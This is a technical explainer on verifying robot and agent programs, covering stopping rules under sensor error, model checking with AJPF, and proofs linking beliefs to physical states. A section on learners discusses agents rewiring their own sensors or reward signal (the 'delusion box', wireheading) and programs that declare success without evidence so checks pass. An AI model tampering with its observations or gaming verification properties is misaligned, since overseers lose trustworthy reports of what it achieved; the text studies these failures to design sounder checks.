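Brafman and colleagues analyse the problem with a logic of knowledge. In this logic, anything the robot knows must be true, whereas its beliefs may be false. K(p), read "the robot knows p", means that p holds in every situation compatible with what the robot has sensed. If the robot is outside the goal in even one of these situations, it does not know that it is in the goal.

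A stopping rule can use only what the robot has sensed, so if it stops the robot in one situation, it also stops it in every other situation that has produced the same readings. The rule is sound only if all those situations are inside the goal, which is what it means for the robot to know it is there. A sound rule can therefore stop the robot only when the robot knows it is in the goal. For a robot that remembers all its readings, a sound and complete rule exists if and only if every possible run includes a moment when the robot knows this.

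The earlier paper *Towards knowledge-level analysis of motion planning* (Brafman, Latombe and Shoham, 1993) gives the exact conditions under which such a rule exists for one class of simple motions. The example of a robot on a line shows how these conditions work.

### A robot on a line

In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) describe a robot on a straight track with positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. It starts at 0. At each step it either stays still or moves one position to the right, and it does not control which. Its only action is to halt, after which it cannot move again. Its sensor reports a position that may be wrong by 1 in either direction, and the goal is to halt at 2, 3 or 4.

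The table compares two rules, "halt when the reading is at least 3" and "halt when the reading is exactly 3":

| Position | Possible readings | At least 3 | Exactly 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1, 0, 1 | Continues | Continues |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2 | Continues | Continues |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | Halts on 3 | Halts on 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | Halts on 3 or 4 | Halts on 3 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | Always halts | Halts on 3 |
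| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | Never gets here | Never halts |

"At least 3" is sound, because no position below 2 can produce a reading of 3 or more, and the robot can't get past 4 without one. The rule is also complete as long as the robot doesn't stay in one place forever. "Exactly 3" is sound but not complete. A robot that reads 2 at position 2, 4 at position 3 and 5 at position 4 has crossed the whole goal without halting, and from position 5 onwards it will never read 3.

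Remembering past readings doesn't let this robot halt any sooner. Since it only moves right, it can't be sure it has reached position 2 until it gets a reading of at least 3, and the rule already halts it on the first such reading.

Van der Meyden's lecture slides, *Knowledge-Based Programs*, show that the instruction "halt when you know that you are in the goal" doesn't pick out the better rule for a robot that uses only its current reading. A robot that halts only on exactly 3 may go on to position 5 and read 4 there. A reading of 4 therefore doesn't tell it that it is in the goal, so it follows the instruction by carrying on. A robot that halts on 3, 4 or 5 never gets past position 4, so for that robot a reading of 4 does mean that it is in the goal. Both rules therefore satisfy the instruction. Brafman and colleagues also found, in their setting, that a program that specifies what a robot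 must know before it acts can have several different implementations.

Memory does matter if halting isn't permanent. In *Knowledge-based programs*, Gammie (2011) wrote a procedure that turns instructions about knowledge into working programs and proved it correct with the proof assistant Isabelle. The part about the robot on the line, *Theory Robot*, lets the robot start moving again whenever it isn't actively holding its position. With a full memory, the robot halts for good once it has learned that it is in the goal. With only a clock and the current reading, it may halt at position 2 on a reading of 3, then read 1 a moment later and stop holding its position.

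### When no rule works

Now shrink the goal to positions 2 and 3. The readings at positions 1 and 3 overlap, because either can produce a 2. That is enough to defeat every possible rule, including one that remembers every reading and counts the steps. Consider two runs:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in run A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Position in run B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Readings in both runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

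In run B the robot must not halt at any of these steps, since it hasn't reached the goal. In run A it has the same information, so it doesn't halt either, even though it has spent two steps at the goal without knowing it. Its next move may take it to position 4.

The same argument gives a general limit. If the sensor may be wrong by up to e positions, a sound and complete rule exists only if the goal is at least

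2e + 1

positions wide. With a goal that starts at position a, the rule is to halt when the reading is at least a + e. The robot then halts at a at the earliest and at a + 2e at the latest. In a narrower goal, the last position inside and the last position before it are close enough together to give the same reading.

For a robot that moves continuously, the goal must also cover the distance d that it travels between readings. If e is the maximum position error, a goal of length 2e + d is always enough. A delivery robot with a position error of up to 5 centimetres that moves at half a metre per second and reads its sensor ten times a second would need a docking zone 15 centimetres long, plus its braking distance.

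The satellite described earlier needs a larger tolerance than the robot on the line, because it may approach its assigned place from any direction, whereas the robot comes from a known side. Suppose that the satellite's measured position may be wrong by up to 3 metres and that it counts as in place within 5 metres. A sound test must then require a measured distance of at most 2 metres. But a satellite that is exactly in place may keep measuring its distance as 3 metres, and so never pass the test. To be sure of recognising that it has arrived, the satellite would need a tolerance of at least 6 metres, twice the error.

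Two robots need even more room to allow for sensor error. Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, put robot A at position 0 and robot B at position 10 and have them approach each other without colliding. Neither can sense the other. With perfect sensors, A halts at 2 and B at 3. If each reading may be wrong by 1, A halts somewhere from 2 to 4 and B somewhere from 5 to 7, so they may end up five positions apart. If A had no position sensor, it would never know that it had gone far enough, so it would never halt and could run into B even if B stood still.

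### Making the goal recognisable

If no sound and complete stopping rule exists, the designer has to change the goal, the sensors or the surroundings, or accept less than a guarantee.

Enlarging the goal is the simplest change where the job allows it. A delivery robot can perhaps use a longer docking zone, but widening the hole for a peg would change the product.

Lazanas and Latombe assume that the robot's surroundings contain landmarks to navigate by, such as radio beacons or the corners of walls. Within a disk around each landmark, the robot knows exactly where it is and moves perfectly. Between the disks it senses nothing, and its direction may be wrong by up to a fixed angle. On each leg, the robot leaves a disk in a planned direction and stops as soon as it enters one of that leg's planned destination disks. It can therefore easily recognise the end of each leg, and the planner only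 has to ensure that the robot can't miss all of those disks.

How far apart the landmarks can be follows from the angle. With a maximum error θ, a robot that starts at a distance D from the centre of a disk is sure to hit it if the radius is at least

D sin θ

In an example from Lazanas and Latombe, θ is 0.09 radians, or about 5 degrees. At that angle, a landmark's disk must have a radius of about 0.9 metres if it is 10 metres away. The example has 23 disks and 25 obstacles. In one simulated run, the robot crossed open ground 11 times before it reached the goal, and the plan guaranteed that it would need at most 12 crossings.

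Their planner finds a guaranteed plan whenever one exists, and its computing time grows only as a polynomial in the number of landmarks. For the general problem in three dimensions, they cite a result which suggests that the time may grow as an exponential of an exponential. But somebody may have to install the landmarks, and at least one must overlap the goal. Otherwise the robot can't reliably achieve the goal unless it is certain to start there.

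A robot's plan can also include steps for taking measurements. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes a robot that starts three units from a wall and moves closer until it knows that the distance is less than two. Its movements are unreliable, so it measures the distance with sonar after each one. The sonar is unreliable too, so when it reads 2, the robot considers it possible that the distance is still 3 and keeps moving.

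Extra measurements never make such a robot less certain. As *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* explains, a reading rules out the positions that are too far from it, and a robot that already knew its exact position still knows it afterwards. If the robot on the line stood still and read first 2 and then 4, it would know it was at position 3. But it could also read 2 every time, so repeated readings can't guarantee certainty where a single reading couldn't.

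Repeated readings can still make success very likely without guaranteeing it. Suppose that the goal is positions 2 and 3, that errors of −1, 0 and +1 are equally likely, and that the robot halts when it reads at least 3. It never halts too early, but if it takes one reading at each position, it overshoots to position 4 in 2 runs out of 9. If the errors are independent, it overshoots in about 5 percent of runs with two readings at each position and about 1 percent with three. LaValle and Hutchinson treat both guaranteed and probabilistic plans as legitimate. A guarantee is most valuable when failure would have serious consequences, but for many tasks the best available plan succeeds only with some probability.

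A robot can also be designed to recognise failure, an approach that LaValle and Hutchinson credit to Bruce Donald. If the goal is positions 2 and 3, a robot that reads 1 and then 3 knows it has succeeded, because it was at 2 or below one step ago and is at 2 or above now. A robot that reads 5 knows it has gone too far. If the robot stops only when it knows it has succeeded or failed, it will sometimes miss the goal but will never wrongly report success.

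### When the error bound is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the stated error limits. Each limit is an environment assumption, meaning an explicit statement about sensors, actuators or the world that a proof relies on. Lazanas and Latombe state that their plans are sure to succeed only if the actual errors stay within these limits.

If the sensor on the line can actually be wrong by 2, the rule "at least 3" may stop the robot anywhere from position 1 to position 5. According to the designer's model, the robot knows that it is in the goal, but the model doesn't include the situation the robot is in. Mars Polar Lander had a similar weakness, because a false signal from a leg could last long enough to pass the software's two-reading test.

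With landmarks, a wrong bound tends to cause the opposite error. If the robot's direction is off by 0.12 radians when the plan allows for 0.09, it can miss a disk that the plan guaranteed it would hit, and it keeps going because it halts only at a landmark. In Lazanas and Latombe's model, the robot has no sense of time, so it can't detect that it should have arrived. A time limit on each leg would be a simple addition. If a robot does detect that it is off the plan, Lazanas and Latombe suggest moving it at random until it enters a region for which the plan has an instruction.

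Sometimes the robot can tell from its readings that a bound is wrong. If the robot on the line reads 0 and then 5, it would need to have moved at least three positions in one step, which is impossible. But if it reads 1, 1 and 3 while it is actually at 0, 1 and 1, it cannot tell that a bound is wrong, because positions 0, 1 and 2 would explain the same readings.

A designer also has to decide what the robot does when it detects a contradiction, because following the definitions literally is dangerous. If no path in Mason's directory fits the readings, Q is empty. The empty set is a subset of every goal, so the test Q ⊆ G succeeds, and the robot halts and reports that it has arrived. The definition of K has the same flaw, since every statement is true in all compatible situations when there are none. The program therefore needs a separate check that Q contains at least one position, and should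 report a fault when it doesn't.

If the designer assumes a larger maximum sensor error, the actual error is less likely to exceed it, but the goal must be wider. On the line, raising the assumed maximum from 1 to 2 raises the minimum goal width from three positions to five. If the designer allows for every error a sensor might conceivably make, hardly any goal will be wide enough.

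## What does model checking an agent's program prove about its conclusions?

Mason's predicate and the rules for the robot on a line are designs, and a programmer can still make mistakes when turning them into code. Model checking looks for such mistakes by trying a program on every input it might receive. Dennis and colleagues used a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) to check the programs for the search robot, the satellites and the cruise control this way.

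### Running the program on every input

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, describe how AJPF works. It extends Java PathFinder, which runs a Java program and, wherever the program could continue in more than one way, later goes back to try the other ways. The GWENDOLEN interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF can run the agent's actual code. Nobody has to rewrite the agent as a simplified model, which might leave out the mistake. A check goes like this:

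1. The engineer reads the code that supplies the agent's percepts and lists every belief or message that could reach the agent.
2. The engineer writes a stand-in for the outside world. Each time the agent acts, the stand-in delivers a random selection from the list.
3. AJPF runs the agent. At each random choice it follows one option, then returns and follows the others.
4. When AJPF reaches a state it has already explored, it abandons that path, because nothing new can follow.
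5. At the end of each reasoning cycle, in which the agent takes in percepts and carries out part of a plan, AJPF compares the run with the property. It looks for a run that breaks the property. If there is none, the property holds for every sequence of inputs from the list.

The search robot's sensor either reports a person in the robot's square or doesn't. If the robot visits nine squares in a fixed order and leaves at the first sighting, there are ten possible runs, one for each square where the first sighting could happen and one with no sighting.

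The stand-in deliberately includes unrealistic inputs. In the cruise control example, the driver can press the brake and the accelerator together. A property that holds for all the inputs also holds for the realistic ones, and as Dennis and colleagues point out, a faulty sensor could report both pedals at once. But a property may fail only on inputs that could never occur. The stand-in also changes the inputs only when the agent acts, so the proof doesn't cover a percept that arrives while the agent is still reasoning.

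### The property language

AJPF has five operators for describing an agent. Dennis and colleagues checked the properties shown below for B, I and A, and the other two examples are illustrations.

| Operator | When it is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B(f) | The agent believes f | □(B(can leave) → (B(found) ∨ B(area empty))): the search robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the person or that the area is empty |
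| G(f) | f is one of the agent's goals | G(leave) U B(leave): the robot keeps the goal "leave" until it has the belief "leave" |
| I(f) | The agent has the goal f and has chosen a plan for it | B(person at S) → ◇(I(person free) ∨ B(person free)): if the lifting robot believes there is a person at S, it eventually intends to free them or believes them free |
| A(f) | The last action to change the environment was f, and this agent took it | □(A(accelerate) → B(safe)): the car accelerates only if it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front |
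| P(f) | The percept f is true in the agent's environment | □(P(person here) → ◇B(person here)): if the sensor reports a person, the robot eventually believes it |

The language combines these with "not", "or" and two operators for time. In AJPF, p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds until then, whereas Rao and Georgeff's version allows q never to hold. The other operator, p R q, means that q holds up to and including the moment when p first holds, or forever if p never does. The symbols □, ◇ and → abbreviate combinations of these.

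An engineer can put only a simple statement inside B, so the language cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. AJPF also generally checks properties only at the end of a reasoning cycle, so it misses a belief that an agent adds and deletes within the same cycle.

### Believing that nothing bad happens

A safety proof traditionally aims at □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens. Dennis and colleagues replace this, too, with a property of the agent's beliefs, □B(¬bad). They explain the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", but those words describe a different formula, □¬B(bad). The two differ when an agent has no opinion:

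| What the agent believes at some moment | B(¬bad) | ¬B(bad) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing bad is happening | True | True |
| It has no opinion | False | True |
| Something bad is happening | False | False |
| Both, in contradiction | True | False |

A car whose distance sensor is unplugged never believes that it is too close to the car in front, so it satisfies □¬B(too close) even if it hits that car. It doesn't satisfy □B(not too close), because it has no belief about the distance.

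The property that Dennis and colleagues checked for the cruise control avoids this problem. It requires the car to believe "safe" whenever it accelerates, so a car that believes neither "safe" nor "too close" must not accelerate. "Safe" has to be a separate belief because the property language doesn't allow "not" inside B. AJPF therefore won't treat "safe" and "too close" as opposites unless the programmer writes rules that make them mutually exclusive.

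None of these formulas implies □¬bad, since a car can wrongly believe that it is safe. The difference between them also matters for conclusions of success, because an agent that merely lacks the belief that work remains hasn't concluded that the work is done. A property about finishing should require the agent to believe that the work is done.

### From believing to finding

To show that the search robot actually finds the person, Dennis and colleagues combined a result from AJPF with assumptions about the world. AJPF established that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it eventually believes it is at each square in turn:

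□¬B(person) → ◇B(at S), for every square S

The paper's version for the three-by-three grid puts the whole formula inside the "always". That would require the robot to keep returning to every square as long as it sees nobody, which its program doesn't do. This is probably a bracketing mistake, because the paper's input to its theorem prover uses the formula given above.

The proof then makes three environment assumptions:

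- Correct sensors: at every moment, the robot believes it sees a person if and only if the two are in the same square.
- Correct movement: at every moment, the robot believes it is at a square if and only if it is there.
- A stationary person: there is a person in some square of the grid, and they never leave it.

The conclusion is that the robot eventually believes it sees the person while the two are in the same square. Dennis and colleagues confirmed this with the Logics Workbench, a program that tests whether one formula follows from others. The argument is also short enough to do by hand:

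1. Let S be the person's square, and suppose that the robot never believes it sees anyone.
2. By the result from AJPF, the robot eventually believes it is at S.
3. By correct movement, it really is at S.
4. The person is still at S, because they never move.
5. By correct sensors, the robot believes it sees a person, which contradicts step 1.
6. So at some moment the robot does believe it sees a person, and by correct sensors the person is in its square.

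Without any one of the assumptions, a particular step fails:

| What is no longer assumed | Step that fails | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor never misses anyone | 5 | The robot is at S and detects nobody |
| The sensor never gives a false alarm | 6 | The robot "sees" someone in an empty square and leaves |
| The robot is where it believes it is | 3 | The wheels jam, and the robot believes it is at S when it isn't |
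| The person stays still | 4 | The person has crawled into a square that the robot has already checked |
| There is a person on the grid | 1 | There is nobody to find |

The proof uses only half of the movement assumption, that the robot is wherever it believes it is. The proof still holds if the robot sometimes fails to realise where it is.

Even that half is too strong for the printed program, which adds the belief "at S" before the robot has got there. Fortunately a weaker assumption is enough for step 3:

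□(B(at S) → ◇(robot at S))

This allows the robot to arrive late. The person is still there when it does, so step 5 works as before. The assumption fails if the robot moves on to another square without ever reaching S.

The theorem applies only when there is someone to find. To show that "area empty" is a sound conclusion, the engineer would also need to establish that the robot marks a square empty only while it believes it is at that square and doesn't believe it sees anyone. If the person were at S, the robot would then never mark S empty, because whenever it believed it was at S, correct movement would mean that it was there, and correct sensors would make it believe that it saw the person. It would therefore never conclude that the area was empty, provided that S was on its list of squares. The weaker movement assumption is not enough for this argument, because a slow robot could mark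 S empty before arriving.

Dennis and colleagues argue that a proof in this form makes its assumptions visible to users. In a detailed simulation of the building, the same assumptions would be in the code, where even its programmers might overlook them. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) uses a similar division for a robot that inspects a nuclear waste store. A contract lists what the agent guarantees, and the team used AJPF to check that the agent's program meets the contract.

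A proof about several agents can also combine separate checks of each one. For the two rescue robots, AJPF verified that if the search robot believes it has found someone, it eventually believes it has sent a message, and that if the lifting robot believes it has received such a message, it eventually believes the person is free. If every message arrives, it follows that when the search robot believes it has found someone, the lifting robot eventually believes that person is free. But this theorem only connects one belief to another, so it would hold even if nobody had been under the rubble.

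### What the satellite study found

The satellite program is a better test of the method, because its programmers hadn't written it with verification in mind. Dennis and colleagues checked it on a laptop with a 2.8-gigahertz processor. The inputs in this table are the beliefs or messages that the stand-in could either deliver or withhold:

| Property | Inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and flying the route both work, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | 2 | 33 | 10 seconds |
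| The same, when one thruster can break but switching fuel lines always repairs it | 4 | 2,890 | 7 minutes 19 seconds |
| If planning works, the satellite eventually believes it is holding its position, or it believes a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| A satellite reports that it is holding its position only if it believes that it is | 4 | 472 | 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| If every satellite responds, the leader eventually believes they have formed a line | 4 | 1,381 | 18 minutes 6 seconds |
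| If every satellite responds, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | 4 | 3,333 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

The number of inputs matters because AJPF has to try every combination. Two inputs can occur in 4 combinations and eight in 256, and the agent may face any of them after each action.

Under the fourth property, the satellite reports success only if it believes it has succeeded, but that belief may still be wrong.

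The first property proves less than it seems to, because the assumption that "flying the route works" already contains most of the conclusion. It means here that once the satellite starts to follow its route, it eventually believes it is in position. AJPF only has to show that the program asks for a route, follows it and then goes from believing "in position" to believing "holding position", which is still worth checking.

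The checks found two gaps that testing had missed, both in situations where information changes quickly. In one, the thruster breaks again after a repair. In the other, a satellite has already aborted its manoeuvre when it learns that a thruster has just broken. The earlier tests had used a "gremlin" program to cause hardware failures at specified points, and the team had also pushed the physical satellites off course by hand. Such tests cover only the failures and timings that somebody chooses, whereas AJPF tried every combination on its list.

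But the list itself had gaps. Checking the second property in the table would have taken too long if all three thrusters could break, so Dennis and colleagues let only one fail. They left thruster failures out of the checks on the leader, so AJPF never ran the leader's plan for a satellite that aborts. As printed, that plan can leave an old report of success in place. Dennis and colleagues also excluded corrupted messages and messages from unknown agents.

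To get from the satellite's belief to its actual position, Dennis and colleagues add one more premise:

B(holding the middle position) → in the middle position

Establishing the premise requires proving both that the sensors are correct and that the control system carries out the program's command. The second proof is needed because the program adds this belief based on its own command, and it requires methods that include the physics of the satellite.

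### How long the checks take now

Those run times are more than a decade old, and newer ones are not dramatically better. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, programmed three warehouse robots in an extension of the GOAL language. Their software first works out all the states that the program can reach, then passes the result to a fast general-purpose model checker such as NuSMV. They used a 2020 laptop:

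| States | Time to work out the states | Time for NuSMV to check two properties |
|---|---|---|
| 1,799 | 1 minute 30 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 16,139 | 55 minutes | 1 minute 35 seconds |
| 45,743 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 24 minutes |

The middle row has almost as many states as the largest satellite check and took 57 minutes in total, while the satellite check took 79. The comparison is rough because the programs, languages and computers all differ, but it suggests that generating the states is still the slow part.

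The newer method has a clear advantage when an engineer wants to check many properties, because it works out the states once and can reuse them, whereas AJPF explores them again for each property. Yang and Holvoet cite an older comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to check a property that the model checker SPIN checked in 65 seconds.

Their system can also account for the probability that each action succeeds. Dennis and colleagues had hoped for such results, since no engineer can promise that a sensor is always right. They gave the example of a theorem that if sensor data and actions are each right 98 percent of the time, then 97 percent of the time the agent never believes it has reached a bad state.

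Model checking has also spread to agents built on language models. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that examines workflow graphs, which set out the steps an agent can take and their possible order. The tool extracts the graph automatically from the software that runs the agent, whereas an engineer using SPIN would have to write about 60 lines by hand for an email-sorting workflow with eight steps. Checking the graph could show that an agent can't finish without a review step, but not that the review's verdict is right.

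### A program that simply declares success

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest a property that AJPF could check for a rover in a nuclear waste store: that it will "eventually believe that it has reached the goal location". In symbols this is ◇B(achieved). A program with a single plan satisfies it:

`+!achieved : {⊤} ← +achieved;`

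Under the plan, an agent with the goal "achieved" adds the belief "achieved", regardless of what else it believes. AJPF would confirm that the property holds in every run, whatever the percepts, even though the rover never moves.

Requiring a reason for a belief doesn't help if the reason is another belief. A search robot that added the beliefs "found" and "can leave" together at its first step would still meet the requirement that it believe it can leave only when it believes it has found the person. The requirement excludes such a program only if the chain of reasons ends in something the program can't add for itself.

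No one would write this program for a real rescue, but milder versions appear among the published examples. The lifting robot that assumes its lifting worked can be proved to eventually believe the person is free, while the one that waits for its sensors cannot, even though it has better evidence. A team that kept changing its program until ◇B(achieved) held might well end up removing the sensor check.

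Checking properties about actions and percepts can distinguish such programs. Suppose a satellite already has a route to its position. The actual program follows the route and waits for the percept "close" before adding the belief "in position". One variant adds the belief at once, and another adds it immediately after starting to follow the route.

| Property | Adds the belief at once | Acts, then adds it | Acts, waits for "close", then adds it |
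|---|---|---|---|
| It eventually believes it is in position | Holds | Holds | Fails if "close" never arrives |
| It doesn't believe this before it has started to follow the route | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| It doesn't believe this before it has received "close" | Fails | Fails | Holds |

In AJPF's language the last property is

P(close) R (P(close) ∨ ¬B(in position))

This formula allows the belief to appear at the same moment as the percept or later, but never earlier. If the percept never arrives, the agent must never form the belief. AJPF tries runs in which "close" arrives late or not at all, so it catches a program that declares success too soon.

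An agent that never concludes anything also satisfies this formula, so the engineer needs a second property to exclude it. For example, the engineer can require that if "close" arrives and stays true after the satellite has started to follow its route, the satellite eventually believes it is in position. Together, the two properties require the agent to wait for the evidence and then eventually draw the conclusion.

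They still allow the belief to become outdated, because the percept only has to have been true once. The stricter property □(B(in position) → P(close)) requires the percept to be true whenever the agent holds the belief. The satellite program would fail it, since the stand-in can withdraw "close" after the satellite has added "in position". That failure would have shown the engineers that the satellite doesn't recheck its position. The search robot can't satisfy a property this strict, because it has to remember squares it can no longer sense.

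The engineer also has to choose the right percept. If the goal is to free a person, a formula that uses the percept "the rubble has moved" would be easy to satisfy and almost worthless.

### A learner that changes what it observes

Properties about percepts work only if the agent can't produce those percepts itself. An agent that learns how to reach its goal might discover that interfering with its sensors is easier than doing the work. Ring and Orseau argued in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) that several kinds of idealised learner would do this. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes.

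One of their learners has a goal and judges whether it has reached the goal from its observations alone. It prefers to succeed early, so success after t steps is worth 2⁻ᵗ. Suppose that honest work takes l steps, and that the shortest series of observations that would count as success has length k. If P is the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, then using the box is worth at least P × 2⁻ᵏ, while working is worth 2⁻ˡ. The agent prefers the box when

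P > 2ᵏ⁻ˡ

If the work takes 10 steps and 3 observations are enough to indicate success, the threshold is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 percent, so the agent would try the box even if it thought the box almost certainly didn't exist. If the work takes no longer than the false observations would, the box has no advantage.

A learner that maximises a reward signal would set the box to show the highest reward, 1, at every step. If it expects an average reward of r without the box, Ring and Orseau calculate that it will use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r). For an average reward of 0.5, this threshold is 67 percent. They argue that a learner rewarded for predicting its observations would use the box too, because the box can make them perfectly predictable. But a learner that seeks knowledge won't use the box consistently, because it gains nothing from observations that it wrote itself.

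Most of this is argument rather than full proof, and it concerns ideal agents that no computer could run exactly. Still, it identifies an assumption that a proof about percepts needs, which is that the agent's actions change what its sensors report only by changing the thing they measure. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) expresses the problem as a function d that turns the true reward into the reward the agent observes. If the agent has altered its sensor to always report 1, d gives 1 whatever the true reward is. A satellite that had altered its "close" percept in the same way would satisfy every property in the table above that an unaltered satellite satisfies, even if it was not close to anything.

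Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, replies that the designer should have the agent judge outcomes by a model of the world instead of by its observations. The agent first learns a model that explains what it has observed and done. It then scores a possible future by what the model implies about the state of the world. A lifting robot would estimate how likely it is that the person is free, given everything it has done and seen, including any tampering with its camera.

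Hibbard's main example has three hidden on-off variables that change at each step by a fixed pattern, except that one of them breaks the pattern 1 percent of the time. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it doesn't, because the score depends on the third variable itself, and the agent would guess worse if it couldn't notice when the pattern breaks.

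For the agents that Hibbard describes, this answers Ring and Orseau's argument, but it isn't a general proof. The designer has to specify the goal before the agent learns its model, and the specification may match nothing in the model. The agent values its observations only because the world is partly unpredictable. In a completely predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing by blinding itself.

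An agent of this kind has no reason to deceive itself, but its model can still be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* illustrates this with someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

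## How can a proof connect the agent's belief to the physical state?

Dennis and colleagues' satellite proof relies on one premise from outside the agent's program, which is that if the satellite believes it is holding the middle position, then it is in the middle position. An engineer can often prove a premise like this by choosing the right test for the belief. That proof then depends on measurable quantities, such as the sensor's maximum error.

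### A margin for error and age

Suppose the satellite counts as in position when it is within t metres of its assigned place. Its measured distance from that place may be wrong by up to e metres, and its true distance can grow by at most v metres per second. The latest reading, r, is T seconds old.

1. When the sensor took the reading, the true distance was at most r + e.
2. Since then, the distance has grown by at most vT.
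3. The distance is therefore now at most r + e + vT.

So the satellite can safely conclude that it is in position if

r ≤ t − e − vT

With t = 10 metres, e = 2 metres, v = 0.5 metres per second and T = 4 seconds, the threshold is 6 metres. A reading of 6 metres could come from a satellite that was really 8 metres away and has since drifted another 2, which puts it at the 10-metre limit. If the threshold were 7 metres, the satellite could be 11 metres away when it concluded that it had arrived.

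The reading has to justify the belief for as long as the satellite holds it. A reading of 6 metres justifies it for 4 seconds, and a reading of 3 metres for 10 seconds. After that, the satellite must take a new reading or withdraw the belief. The printed satellite program does neither, so a better threshold alone would make the premise true for only a few seconds.

The value of v matters just as much. A satellite flying through its assigned place at 3 metres per second could be 12 metres further away after 4 seconds, so the threshold would be negative and no reading could pass, which is correct. The printed program gets this case wrong because it ignores speed. An engineer could use the satellite's measured speed for v, with an allowance for measurement error and acceleration.

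The stricter threshold can cause missed completions. The satellite must come within t − 2e − vT of its place, which is 4 metres here, to guarantee that it passes the test even when the sensor reads too high. If this value is negative, the goal is too narrow to recognise reliably.

### A logic with true and perceived values

The margin argument is short because it covers a single reading and a single decision. An agent that repeatedly observes, decides and moves needs a proof about the whole cycle. *Dynamic Doxastic Differential Dynamic Logic for Belief-Aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Martins, Platzer and Leite, 2019) presents d4L, a logic for such proofs ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). Three air crashes that killed 574 people prompted the work. The researchers believe sensor failures gave the pilots false beliefs in those crashes.

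d4L extends an existing logic for programs that control moving machines. In the existing logic, a program can contain ordinary commands and also differential equations, such as alt′ = −1, which means that the altitude falls by one unit per unit of time. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α. d4L makes three additions:

- **Two variables for each quantity.** The variable alt is the aeroplane's true altitude, and altₐ is the altitude as the pilot perceives it.
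- **Possible worlds.** The pilot has a set of worlds that they consider possible, and each gives altₐ a value. B(φ) is true if φ holds in all of them.
- **A learning operator.** L(γ) runs the program γ inside each of the pilot's worlds. It changes what the pilot believes and leaves the aeroplane where it is, whereas flying changes the true altitude and leaves the beliefs alone.

A pilot who reads an altimeter with a maximum error of ε learns

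L(altₐ := ∗ ; ?(altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε²)

The first step lets altₐ take any value, which erases the pilot's old beliefs about altitude. The second discards every world in which altₐ is more than ε from the true altitude. If the aeroplane is at 3,000 feet and ε is 100 feet, altₐ ranges from 2,900 to 3,100 feet in the remaining worlds.

This set-up has a trap for anyone who wants to prove B(achieved) → achieved. True values are the same in all of the pilot's worlds, so B(alt > 1,000) is true exactly when alt > 1,000 is. If an engineer defines "achieved" using only true values, the formula holds automatically and proves nothing about the sensor. For the satellite, the formula worth proving is

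B(distanceₐ ≤ 6) → distance ≤ 10

which links a perceived value to a true one.

### The aeroplane proof

Martins and colleagues use d4L to prove that a very simple aeroplane never hits the ground. It can only climb or descend, always at 1,000 feet per second. With altitude in thousands of feet and time in seconds, its vertical speed is 1 or −1, and it repeats this cycle:

1. The pilot reads the altimeter.
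2. If the pilot believes that altₐ > T + ε, the aeroplane descends. If the pilot considers it possible that altₐ is T + ε or less, it climbs.
3. The aeroplane flies for less than T seconds, and the cycle starts again.

At a speed of 1, the aircraft loses less than T units of height before the next decision. The pilot's test therefore leaves a margin of T for the descent and ε for altimeter error.

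The aeroplane starts above the ground. If one cycle always leaves it above the ground, then any number of cycles will. A cycle in which it climbs is obviously safe. For a cycle in which it descends, the argument is as follows:

1. The pilot believes that altₐ > T + ε, or the aeroplane would not be descending.
2. The pilot has learned the altimeter's error limit, and so also believes that alt ≥ altₐ − ε.
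3. The pilot therefore believes that alt > T.
4. The statement alt > T contains no perceived value, so if the pilot believes it, it is true of the real aeroplane.
5. The aeroplane descends by less than T, so it is still above the ground at the end of the cycle.

The fourth step infers a fact from the pilot's belief. This inference is valid only because the model decides which of the worlds the pilot considers possible to discard by comparing them with the true altitude. In a real aeroplane whose altimeter has a blocked tube, the pilot's beliefs are not checked against the true altitude, so the proof does not apply.

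The direction of the error limit is easy to get wrong, and the paper prints it in three forms:

| Error limit | What it rules out | Effect on the aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| alt − altₐ < ε (in an introductory example) | Altimeter reads far too low | Unsafe: the altimeter may show 5,000 feet at 500 feet, and the pilot descends |
| altₐ − alt < ε (in the proof) | Altimeter reads far too high | Safe, but the aeroplane never descends |
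| (altₐ − alt)² ≤ ε² (in a later example) | Both | Safe, and the aeroplane descends when it is high enough |

The proof is correct, and its limit has the right direction, but it allows altₐ to be far too low. Under the paper's definitions, the pilot always considers some very low altitude possible, so the pilot never believes that it is safe to descend and climbs forever. The safety proof doesn't rule this out, because an aeroplane that only climbs never hits the ground.

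With the two-sided limit, the same proof works and the pilot can descend. The lowest altitude the pilot considers possible is alt − ε, which must exceed T + ε, so the true altitude must be above T + 2ε. If T is 1 second and ε is 100 feet, that is 1,200 feet.

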